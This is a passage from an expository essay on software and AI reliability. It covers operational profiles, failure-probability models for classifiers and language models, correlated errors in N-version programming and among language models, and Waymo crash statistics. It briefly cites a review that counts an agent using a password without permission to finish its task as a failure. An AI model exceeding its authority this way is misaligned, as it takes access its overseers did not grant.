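This is the usual formula for failure probability with similar inputs grouped together, and it works for both learned models and hand-written programs. The table applies it to a hypothetical language model that fails on 0.1 percent of easy tasks, 2 percent of moderate ones and 10 percent of hard ones. The last column, (1 − *p*)^100, is the probability of completing 100 tasks without a failure, assuming that tasks fail independently.

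| User | Easy / moderate / hard tasks | Failure probability | Chance of 100 tasks without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 / 9 / 1% | 0.37% | 69% |
| A, with slightly harder work | 85 / 9 / 6% | 0.87% | 42% |
| B | 10 / 30 / 60% | 6.6% | 0.1% |

A benchmark with equal numbers of each type would give a failure probability of 4 percent, which is eleven times too high for user A and too low for user B.

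If the profile puts 5 percent of tasks in the table's easiest type when they belong in the hardest, the predicted failure rate is too low by 0.05 × (10 − 0.1), or about half a percentage point. If all three types failed equally often, the profile would be unnecessary. No mix of these tasks can fail more than 10 percent of the time, so a developer could promise that limit to a user whose profile is unknown.

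This approach assumes that tasks within a type fail at similar rates. If "moderate" covers short scripts that fail 1 percent of the time and spreadsheets that fail 11 percent of the time, a user who sends only spreadsheets will see an 11 percent failure rate, even if the average for the type is 2 percent. Narrower types reduce this problem, but there are more of them to test.

### Dividing a classifier's inputs into cells

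In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) use extremely narrow types, dividing the whole input space into small cells. For each cell, they estimate how often inputs fall there in use and how often the classifier gets them wrong. They multiply the two estimates and add up the results for all the cells.

The method for estimating the error in a cell draws on research on robustness, which tests whether a classifier gives the same answer to slightly altered versions of an input. Robustness doesn't measure correctness, since a classifier that answers "dog" to every picture is perfectly robust. The tester therefore also needs the correct label for the whole cell. Researchers had already found that in real image datasets, pictures with different correct labels are at least a distance 2*r* apart, where *r* is three to seven times the size of the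 alterations that robustness tests normally use. If a cell is smaller than *r*, all its inputs should share one label.

Their main example comes from a challenge that the engineering company Siemens Mobility set. The inputs are points in the unit square, and the classifier must predict which of two colours each point has. The calculation has four steps.

1. **Cells.** From the closest points of different colours, the researchers estimated *r* at 0.004013. They chose cells with sides of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250, or 62,500, cells.
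2. **Profile.** They placed a small, smooth hill over each recorded point and added the hills together, a technique called kernel density estimation. The total height at a cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's area, estimates the probability that the next input will fall there. This step needs no labels.
3. **Errors.** They drew random points in each cell and counted how many the classifier got wrong. If the cell contained recorded points, those supplied the correct label. If it contained points of both colours, they assumed that the classifier was always wrong there. If it was empty, they took the classifier's own most common answer as correct.
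4. **Sum.** They multiplied each cell's probability *q*ᵢ by its error *p*ᵢ and added the results.

Both quantities are estimates, so the sum is uncertain too. If all the estimates are independent of one another, its variance is

Σ (*p*ᵢ² · Var(*q*ᵢ) + *q*ᵢ² · Var(*p*ᵢ) + Var(*q*ᵢ) · Var(*p*ᵢ)).

Adding 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate gives an upper bound at 97.5 percent confidence. Zhao and colleagues assume independence mainly to keep the mathematics manageable, and they admit that it is hard to justify.

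### Results on five datasets

The researchers applied the model to three sets of points and to two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles).

| Dataset | Test error | Average error, all cells equal | Error weighted by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Synthetic points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
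| Synthetic points, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

In the Siemens example, weighting by the operational profile raises the error from 0.30 to 0.49 percent because the boundary between the two colours, where most mistakes happen, runs through the most heavily used part of the square. On the sparse points, use is spread almost evenly, so the weights make little difference.

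On the sparse dataset, the test error is nearly ten times the failure probability that Zhao and colleagues estimate. They consider their estimate more trustworthy because it draws on many more test cases. But they also assume that the data follow actual use, which would make the test error an unbiased estimate of the failure probability, so the gap gives reason to doubt their figure. The most likely explanation is their rule for empty cells, which takes the classifier's own vote as the correct label. If the classifier mislabels a whole empty cell, the cell counts as free of errors. The researchers acknowledge that the rule fails wherever the classifier does worse than guessing, and they suggest paying people to label such regions.

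Their upper bounds also look too tight. For the Siemens example, they list an estimate of 0.4891 percent, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.4899 percent. With that variance, their formula gives a bound of 0.88 percent. The published bounds fit the formula only if the figures listed as variances are standard deviations.

### The difficulty with images

A grid that works for points in a square is impractical for images. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and splitting each pixel's range in half would produce 2^784 cells, a number with 237 digits. The researchers therefore trained a second network to compress each image into 8 numbers for MNIST or 16 for CIFAR-10, and estimated the profile in that smaller space. They then tested the classifier on slightly altered images from only the most frequently used cells (170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10). At the speeds they report, this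 took about 20 hours of computing for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10. They give no upper bounds for the images.

The untested cells also need a failure probability. The cautious choice is to assume that every use in them fails, but if the tested cells cover 99 percent of use, the estimated overall failure probability cannot fall below 1 percent.

For both image datasets, the weighted error is higher than the test error because small alterations often changed the classifiers' answers. Whether those answers would also go wrong in use depends on whether such alterations occur there. The model treats every input within a small region as equally likely, whereas real pictures vary through things like lighting, which changes many pixels together. Zhao and colleagues list this as one of five unsolved difficulties. The others are estimating a profile in so many dimensions, finding correct labels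 for new inputs, measuring rare errors within a region efficiently, and choosing which regions to test without bias. (For some small regions, formal methods can replace sampling with a proof that no input is misclassified.)

### From a classifier to a safety argument

A classifier's misclassification rate does not show whether the machine containing it is safe. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) makes the estimate part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The top-level claim is that the whole system is acceptably safe. Narrower claims support it, down to a claim about the classifier's error rate, which is based on the evidence from the cells.

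Their main example is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment. They first looked for hazards by tracing the data that flows between its parts and asking what would happen if a value were wrong, late or missing. For example, a wrong label could bring the vehicle too close to a pipe. They then drew a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of smaller failures that lead to an accident. Engineers can work backwards through such a tree from an acceptable accident rate to the reliability each part needs. Suppose the owner accepts one dangerous approach in 10,000, and a dangerous approach requires both a wrong label and a failure of the acoustic backup. If the backup fails once in 100 approaches, the classifier can be allowed to fail once in 100 too, provided the two fail independently.

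The calculation starts from an acceptable accident rate. Dong and colleagues suggest basing it on the records of human divers and of people who steer vehicles remotely, but they note a lack of data on how often either group has accidents. Their argument therefore has a complete structure but no figure for the acceptable rate. It also covers only the labelling of objects, and leaves the vehicle's ability to locate and track them for later work.

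For images, Dong and colleagues replaced the most frequently used cells with a random sample of regions around recorded images, and weighted each region by the estimated profile. This seems to count the profile twice. If region A is used nine times as often as region B, which is the same size, a dataset that follows actual use will already contain nine times as many images from A. Weighting each of those images nine times as heavily raises A's share of the total weight from 90 to 98.8 percent, so errors in B hardly count. A plain average over the recorded images would be the better estimate if the data follow actual use, as the researchers assume.

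They also used the model to compare training methods. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on inputs altered to mislead it, lowered the estimated failure probability for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the underwater images. But for a wheeled robot that had to recognise traffic signs, it cut a standard detection score from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that such a large loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness.

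### Language models and the next *n* tasks

Language models have no obvious grid of cells, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues return to broad task types. They calculate the probability that a model completes the next *n* tasks without a failure. If the model's failure probability *p* were known exactly, this would be (1 − *p*)^*n*, as in the table for users A and B. Since *p* is uncertain, they average over an observer's beliefs about *p* after testing, as Littlewood and Strigini did for hours of operation. If the observer initially considers all values of *p* equally likely, 100 successes in a row again give an almost exactly even chance of another 100.

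Their full model has three levels: task types such as Python programming, the domains they belong to, such as coding, and the language model as a whole. Test results for one task type shift the estimates for others in the same domain, which helps when one of them has few tests. Results in one domain don't affect the estimates for another, because the researchers assume that skill at coding does little to predict skill at law. The user's profile then supplies the weights for combining the estimates.

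The observer's starting beliefs can affect the answer, and no single choice is clearly right, so the researchers use a range. An observer might believe that a model succeeds on 80 to 90 percent of reasoning tasks, about as firmly as if the belief came from 30 to 100 observations. The researchers run the calculation for many starting beliefs within those limits and report the lowest and highest results. In their simplest example, a coin lands heads 3 times in 10. One conventional starting belief gives an estimated chance of heads of 0.36, while their range of beliefs gives estimates from 0.29 to 0.43. (They print 0.31 to 0.38, which is narrower than their limits imply.) The range of estimates narrows as test results accumulate.

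One study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 on two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks, and estimated that each had an 80 to 87 percent chance of succeeding on the next task. At those rates, the chance of ten successes in a row is about 11 to 25 percent.

They also varied the operational profile by changing the mix of question types. Sonnet 4.5 scored 90 percent on the yes-or-no reading questions and 84 percent on the multiple-choice ones, while GPT-4o scored 91 and 55 percent. When the share of multiple-choice questions increases from 10 to 90 percent, Sonnet's failure probability rises from 10.6 to 15.4 percent and GPT-4o's from 12.7 to 41.2 percent.

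The study demonstrates the method clearly but is poor evidence about GPT-4o, because its published results contradict each other. With the weights the researchers used, the listed scores imply an overall success rate of about 68 percent for GPT-4o, well below their range of 80 to 87 percent. In describing the curves, they also rank GPT-4o second on the questions where it has by far the lowest listed score.

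A simulation with a known success rate of 58.6 percent was meant to test whether the method finds the right answer. Using the true profile instead of one based on dataset sizes cut the error of a simple Bayesian model from 1.3 to 0.8 percentage points with small samples, but raised it from 0.5 to 0.7 points with samples ten times as large. The two profiles gave such similar answers that this was a weak test of whether the profile matters. In two of the three large-sample results for the researchers' own method, the reported median lies outside the 90 percent interval, which is impossible.

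### Tasks that depend on one another

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues require each task to start in a new conversation, with no memory of earlier ones. They allow a task to include several related prompts, but exclude agents that carry memory or the effects of tool use from one task to the next. Such agents can fail in bursts, which makes the formula badly wrong. For example, an agent might occasionally save a wrong address in its notes and then fail 20 tasks in a row. If it fails 1 percent of its tasks overall, its chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure is about 94 percent, but the formula gives 37 percent.

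The researchers tried leaving 300 reading questions in a single conversation, but they modeled the effect only by raising the success rate on those questions from 91.5 percent to 94 or 94.5 percent. The outcomes in the model were still independent, so this does not show how well the method works when outcomes are dependent.

### Does anyone know the profile?

The main objection to all these models is that nobody knows the operational profile of a general-purpose language model. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no usage data, so they weighted tasks by benchmark size, which made the profile 15 percent coding and 85 percent reading. They acknowledge that this is no substitute for real usage data.

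Profiles also change, partly because of the models themselves. Suppose a new version halves the failure probability for easy, moderate and hard tasks, and user A is so impressed that she starts sending it user B's mix of work. Her overall failure probability still rises, from 0.37 percent to 3.3 percent, because her new mix of tasks is harder.

One reply is to measure actual use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point to an OpenAI report on how people use ChatGPT and to Clio, a system that gathers statistics on people's AI tasks while protecting their privacy. Building a profile takes far less information than testing, because someone only has to sort the requests by type, not judge the answers. With 10,000 logged requests, the standard error for a type that makes up 1 percent of them is about 0.1 percentage points, so sampling error is a minor problem for broad types. The greater risk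 is that the logs no longer represent current users, or that the average profile fits few individual customers.

Monitoring can catch some of these changes. Zhao and colleagues suggest updating the profile while the system is running and adding a detector for sudden shifts. The detector can react only after a shift has begun, and a more sensitive one raises more false alarms. Pan and colleagues make monitoring part of the reliability claim. In their September 2026 review, a claim consists of a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence, and the evidence can go out of date even when the model has not changed. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component appears to have failed, but the old failure rate no longer applies because the document collection has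 changed.

A profile also allows a check on the prediction. If user A sends 50,000 tasks, the model predicts about 185 failures. A count of 600 would mean that the profile or the failure rates are wrong, while a low count might only mean that people missed some failures. Pan and colleagues note that such checks are rarely possible for AI systems because incident reports seldom include how much the system was used. They want registries to publish usage figures such as task-hours or tool calls. Until then, they use incident reports to study causes but do not calculate rates from them.

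The review also recommends accelerated testing, which concentrates on difficult conditions such as corrupted memory or failing tools so that failures appear sooner. The results can support a failure probability only if they are weighted by how often those conditions occur, so accelerated testing also needs an operational profile. Pan and colleagues distinguish faults in a component, faults in an agent's working loop, conduct that exceeds the agent's authority, and breakdowns among several agents or in their oversight. Because exceeding its authority counts as a failure, an agent that finishes its task by using a password without permission has failed.

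The most convincing reply to the objection is to make a separate reliability claim for each domain. A hospital that uses a language model only to summarise discharge letters can count its letters, sort them by type and test each type, much as an engineer would for conventional software. The vendor can publish failure rates by task type and let the hospital, which knows its own work far better, weight them by how often it does each task. The objection still applies to a single reliability figure for a general-purpose model, because that figure would average over users whose failure probabilities could differ by a factor of 18, as those of A and B do.

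## Redundant versions and correlated errors

When one program fails too often, engineers can run several and combine their answers. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from the same specification. All N programs process every input, and a voter outputs the majority answer. The teams will presumably make different mistakes, so the correct versions should usually outvote a faulty one.

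If each of three versions fails with probability *p*, and they fail independently of one another, then at least two of them fail on the same input with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³,

which for small *p* is very nearly 3*p*². Butler and Finelli work this out for versions that each fail once in a million inputs. Two or more fail together on only 3 inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, a single version has a 1 in 278 chance of failing within an hour, while the voted system has about 1 chance in 93 million.

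The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli say, the hourly risk of system failure could be anywhere from zero to about 1 percent. The upper limit is actually about half that, because the system fails only when at least two versions fail together. That is still one and a half times the risk of running one version alone.

Engineers were using redundant versions by the 1980s. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention a pair of programs that controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and another pair that set railway signals around Gothenburg. If the two signalling programs disagreed, the lights turned red. When a system has a safe state like this, versions that fail differently do little harm, and the danger is that both give the same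 wrong answer. A flight-control system that must keep working has no such state, so any failure by a majority of its versions is dangerous, even if their wrong answers differ.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson published their test of independence in 1986. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The specification came from an earlier experiment, which had exposed its ambiguities, and the students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every version.

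The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of an additional "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. They estimated that a million unusual events like those the inputs represented would take about twenty years to occur in real use.

The versions were good individually. Six never failed, and the average failure probability was 0.0007. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times the 126 or so that would be expected if the versions failed independently. The test statistic was 100.51, whereas under independence it would exceed 2.33 only one time in a hundred.

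Some pairs of versions failed on the same inputs far more often than that overall figure suggests. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Version 20, from California, failed on 936, including all of those 323. If the two versions had failed independently, they would have failed on the same input less than once on average.

The faults behind the shared failures were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. This omission made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version also failed in all 37 of those cases. Knight and Leveson attribute both faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical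 analysis and geometry, not to the specification.

### How much the vote still gained

Redundant versions can improve reliability even when their failures are correlated. Based on the published counts, a majority vote among three versions picked at random from the 27 would have failed on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with 702 for an average single version, a 19-fold improvement. If the versions had kept their individual failure probabilities but failed independently, the improvement would have been about 640-fold.

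Voting works well against a fault that only one team makes, and much of the gain came from outvoting one bad program, version 22. It produced 9,656 of the 18,962 failures. Only 1,255 inputs caused more than one version to fail, so at least 87 percent of version 22's failures occurred when all the others were right.

Hatton's 1997 analysis of the same data gives a smaller gain. According to Daniels and Tudor, Hatton estimated that three voting versions were 5 to 9 times better than a single version "typical of the current state of the art". The figure may be lower because the baseline is different from the average of the 27 versions. Hatton concluded that several versions are preferable when failure is expensive, because nobody knows how to make one really good version.

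Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, accept that diverse software has been more reliable "on average" in the known experiments. But they doubt that diversity is always the more cost-effective choice, because that depends on how strongly the versions' failures are related. Daniels and Tudor point out that Hatton never said "always". An average gain also gives little assurance to a project that will build only one set of versions and can't tell in advance whether it will get a pair like 8 and 20.

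### The critics and the reply

The experiment annoyed supporters of N-version programming, mainly Avižienis at UCLA and his former students Kelly, Lyu and Joseph. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

The critics said their own experiments had given different results. In a UCLA study with six versions, for example, identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson replied that nobody had tested those versions for independence, and that counting identical faults does not establish it. Two different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of two programs, can cause failures on the same input. The voter compares outputs, so it doesn't matter whether the underlying faults are similar.

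Critics also complained that the versions were casual classroom work and that 200 tests were too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their programs before the 200 tests, and that the finished versions failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. (One of those experiments had an average failure rate of 0.27, though Knight and Leveson concede that its inputs may have been chosen to be difficult.) Critics objected to the small size of the programs too, but the UCLA program they held up as larger had 1,288 lines, which is also small by industrial standards. Its 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the programmers less room to differ.

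Joseph objected that a voted system should count as failing only if the versions produce similar wrong outputs. That definition works for the Gothenburg signals but not for a system that has to deliver an answer. Knight and Leveson observe that, under it, a program that aborts every time would be perfectly reliable.

Their best evidence came from a repeat of the experiment by a NASA-led group that included Kelly, one of the critics. The group tested 20 versions from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. Voting among three versions cut the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002, a 30-fold reduction. If the versions had failed independently, the reduction would have been at least 55-fold.

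The reply leaves some doubt because all the programmers were students or recent students, and professionals might have fewer mistakes in common, or more. One participant with over ten years' professional experience had failures that coincided with those of a student who had none, but this is a single case. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem. That was enough to undermine reliability figures based on multiplying failure probabilities, because this calculation requires independence to hold for the system in question.

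### Why separate teams fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already explained how versions written in complete isolation can have related failures. Inputs that are hard for one programmer tend to be hard for the others.

Let θ(*x*) be the share of all the programmers who might have written the program whose versions would fail on input *x*. This is the input's difficulty. If *q*(*x*) is the operational profile, a version by a randomly chosen programmer has the failure probability

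E[θ] = Σ *q*(*x*) · θ(*x*).

Now choose two programmers separately. On a given input *x*, both versions fail with probability θ(*x*)², since neither programmer influenced the other. Averaging over inputs gives

P(both fail) = Σ *q*(*x*) · θ(*x*)² = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is the value expected if failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally difficult. So isolating the teams makes their versions' failures independent on any given input, but not across all inputs. When one version fails, the input was probably hard, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

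Suppose 1 percent of inputs each cause half of all possible versions to fail, and the rest cause no failures. A single version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5 percent. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.005² of inputs, or 0.0025 percent. They fail together on 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.25 percent, which is 100 times as often. The table compares this with other ways of spreading the same average failure probability over the inputs.

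| Difficulty of the inputs | Two versions both fail | Majority of three fails | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input defeats 0.5% of versions | 0.0025% | 0.0075% | 67-fold |
| 10% of inputs defeat 5% of versions | 0.025% | 0.073% | 7-fold |
| 1% of inputs defeat 50% of versions | 0.25% | 0.50% | None |
| 0.625% of inputs defeat 80% of versions | 0.40% | 0.56% | Slight loss |

In the last two rows, three versions do no better than one, or do worse. When more than half of all programmers would get an input wrong, the majority vote is usually wrong, and adding versions makes a wrong vote more likely.

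Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of input difficulty, so they constructed a milder hypothetical case in which about 99 percent of inputs cause no failures and no input causes more than a tenth of versions to fail. Even then, reducing the failure probability below one in a billion took 17 versions, compared with five if versions failed independently.

By Knight and Leveson's counts, two versions picked at random from the 27 failed together on roughly 13 inputs in a million, about 36 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. This ratio is higher than the tenfold excess in the number of inputs on which at least two versions failed, because hard inputs often caused more than two to fail, and two inputs caused eight to fail.

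The theory describes the average pair of versions. A particular pair might never fail on the same input, and many pairs in the experiment never did, but it is hard to know whether a given pair is one of these.

### Choosing methods that fail differently

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the versions come from the same population of programmers. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989), asked what happens if a project deliberately uses two development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The probability that both versions fail becomes

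E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The variance term is now a covariance, which can be negative, unlike a variance. If the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the two versions fail together less often than independence predicts.

Now suppose methods A and B each have a set of hard inputs, 1 percent of the total, on which half the versions written by that method fail. If the two sets are the same, a version from A and a version from B both fail on 0.25 percent of inputs, as before. If the sets don't overlap, the two versions never fail together. Their joint failure rate equals the rate expected under independence when 1 percent of A's hard inputs are also hard for B. The two methods must therefore share almost no hard inputs to reach the rate that engineers used to assume, and using another programming language probably won't reduce the overlap that much if the difficulty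 is in the geometry.

A project would also have to show that it had succeeded. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, consider the benefit of diversity well established but the reliability of any particular diverse system hard to assess, because somebody has to measure the dependence between versions. Nobody can measure it for extreme reliability targets. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, the system would fail about 3 times in 10 billion hours. If the true rate of coincident failures were one in 10 million hours, more than 300 times as high, a century of testing would still probably show none. The joint failure probability has to be measured directly, which requires the impossibly long tests that redundancy was supposed to avoid.

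Daniels and Tudor reported in 2022 that the European aviation agency was promoting, but not requiring, dissimilar software for flight controls, and that its American counterpart took a different view.

### Language models as versions

Language models have removed much of the cost of N-version programming, which was always the main practical objection to it. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have begun to generate many versions of a program from one specification. If one model writes them all, Eckhardt and Lee's theory applies almost unchanged, with the model in place of the population of programmers and θ(*x*) as the share of its programs that fail on *x*. The theory applies in the same way to majority voting among repeated answers from one model.

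Using different models helps less than it could because they often make the same errors. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applicants' CVs. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

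Models with the same developer or the same architecture (the design of the network) made more similar errors. But large, accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This makes it harder to build a very reliable system by combining the best models available, because they are the least likely to correct one another's errors.

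The 60 percent figure is how often models agree when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong on the same question, which is what Knight and Leveson measured. A reliability calculation needs both numbers. Suppose two models each get 10 percent of four-option questions wrong, and we use one to judge the other by checking whether their answers match. The right-hand column uses the 60 percent figure and an invented figure of 8 percent for how often both are wrong.

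| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 1% | 8% |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 0.3% | 4.8% |
| Error rate the judge reports (true rate 10%) | 18.7% | 7.2% |
| Share of wrong answers the judge accepts | 3% | 48% |

The judge catches nearly every real mistake when errors are independent, though it also marks many correct answers wrong. When errors are correlated, it misses almost half of the real mistakes. A reader who saw only the reported 7.2 percent would have no reason to suspect this.

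Correlated errors also make majority voting less reliable. If three such models have independent errors, at least two are wrong on 2.8 percent of questions. If every pair is wrong together on 8 percent, at least two of the three are wrong on between 8 and 12 percent, so the vote could be wrong more often than any single model.

Software engineers made the same mistake decades ago when they treated agreement between programs as evidence of correctness. Knight and Leveson describe proposals to test two versions against each other on huge numbers of inputs and accept any answer on which they agreed. Some early experiments did this and so could not detect errors that both versions shared. The risk is now greater in code review, where automated reviewers increasingly check AI-written code, as at the company that He and colleagues studied. If the reviewer is a language model that tends to miss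 the same errors the author makes, its approval is weaker evidence that the code is correct than its error rate suggests.

### Where the shared errors come from

Versions of a conventional program share a specification, and a mistake in it will appear in every version that follows it. Knight and Leveson's experiment could not have detected such a mistake, because the gold program they compared the versions against implemented the same requirements. The coincident failures they did find arose because people found the same parts of the problem hard. Programmers with different training, working 3,000 miles apart, made mistakes in the same geometry.

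Language models are trained on much of the same data, though they have no full specification to share. OpenAI's audit found that this data includes tasks from the same benchmark. Models can learn the same errors from shared data, as Northcutt and colleagues found with image classifiers that reproduced their labellers' mistakes. Developers also use similar architectures and training methods. Kim, Garg and their co-authors found that common architecture explains part of the correlation between models' errors. But comparing finished models can't cleanly separate the effect of shared data from the difficulty of some questions, which even models trained on entirely different text would get wrong.

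In both fields, improving the individual versions may make their remaining failures more alike. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing tends to catch faults peculiar to one program and miss the common ones, because test writers are likely to share the programmers' misconceptions. A similar process could explain why the most accurate language models have the most correlated errors. As models improve, they may lose the mistakes peculiar to each and keep those that come from shared data and methods.

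Littlewood and Miller's condition suggests pairing a model with something likely to fail on different inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong, and a second language model might too, but a calculator won't. For other tasks, the check can be a compiler, a database lookup or a person who knows the subject. A program with a proof of correctness is an especially good choice. Such checks cover only some of what a language model does, and a person who has seen the model's answer before judging it is no longer a separate version.

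Dependence between failures is much easier to measure for language models than for flight-control software, because language models fail much more often. Anyone considering a second model can run both on the same 1,000 requests and count how often both fail. If each model fails on 100 requests, about 10 joint failures would be expected if the failures were independent. A count of 80 would show that the second model adds very little.

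## Road records of automated vehicles

Driverless taxis have the largest published operating record of any learned system that researchers can compare with people doing the same job. The cars use trained networks to interpret sensor data, and their record comes from real traffic rather than a test set. Their crash rate is only a rough measure of their failure rate, because it leaves out mistakes that don't cause a crash and includes crashes that someone else caused.

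### How many miles it takes

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The United States has about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. The failure-free bound of 3/*n* falls to that rate after about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurs along the way, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

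Showing a modest improvement takes far longer. Suppose the vehicles' true death rate is 20 percent below the human rate. Over 4.97 billion miles, they would be expected to cause 43 deaths, compared with 54 for human drivers. A count of 43 typically varies by 6.6 through chance, so the gap of 11 is just large enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the vehicles are safer. The test would still succeed only about half the time, because the actual count could easily exceed 43. Raising the chance of success to 80 percent takes about 11 billion miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, discussed below, takes the 4.97 billion figure from Kalra and Paddock's study.

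Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. But measuring common events or detecting large differences takes far fewer miles, as *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains. Waymo has since benefited from both.

### The record to June 2026

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those in police records from the same areas, excluding freeways, and counts every crash regardless of fault.

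| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes / number expected of humans | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 / 1,024 | 82% (79 to 85) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 / 437 | 82% (77 to 85) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 / 58 | 95% (85 to 99) |

The counts were calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and the intervals from those counts. The intervals reflect only random variation in Waymo's crash counts, not uncertainty in the human rate.

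Some of the city figures are much weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where it has driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, and a fleet that was no safer would have a 15 percent chance of having none.

Waymo's employees developed the method for comparing its crash rates with human benchmarks. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) applied it to the company's first 7.1 million driverless miles. They found significantly fewer injury crashes and police-reported crashes, but the comparison for crashes with any property damage was inconclusive. The team's peer-reviewed follow-up, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and was the first such study to draw statistical conclusions about serious injuries. For collisions between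 vehicles at intersections, it found 91 percent fewer crashes in which an airbag opened, with a confidence interval of 76 to 98 percent. Waymo publishes its current figures itself and says they use the same methods.

The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of US car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, preprint) covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo vehicles had 64 crashes that a person would probably or possibly have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, a ratio of 0.32 (interval 0.25 to 0.40).

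Waymo's rate of crashes with a known injury was 81 percent lower than the human rate. Seven more Waymo crashes had an unknown injury status, and if all of them caused injuries, the reduction would still be about 72 percent. The record was too short to answer some narrower questions. Waymo's cars collided with cyclists three times, a rate 19 percent above the human one, but the interval runs from 62 percent below it to 269 percent above.

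Many of the 64 crashes reveal little about the software's mistakes. The Waymo car was standing still in 28 of them, and the researchers judged that it was not the main contributor in 54. Counting crashes regardless of fault avoids arguments about blame, and the human benchmark also includes drivers who were not at fault.

### Are deaths settled?

Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles to determine whether they have fewer crashes with injuries, airbag deployments or serious injuries than the average driver in the same places, if the benchmark is roughly right. The same comparison cannot yet be made for deaths because, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the company still has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately.

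Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles applies only to a record without a death. At its recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would have passed that mileage in July 2026, but its cars have been in at least one fatal crash. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another vehicle, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, on tucson.com.

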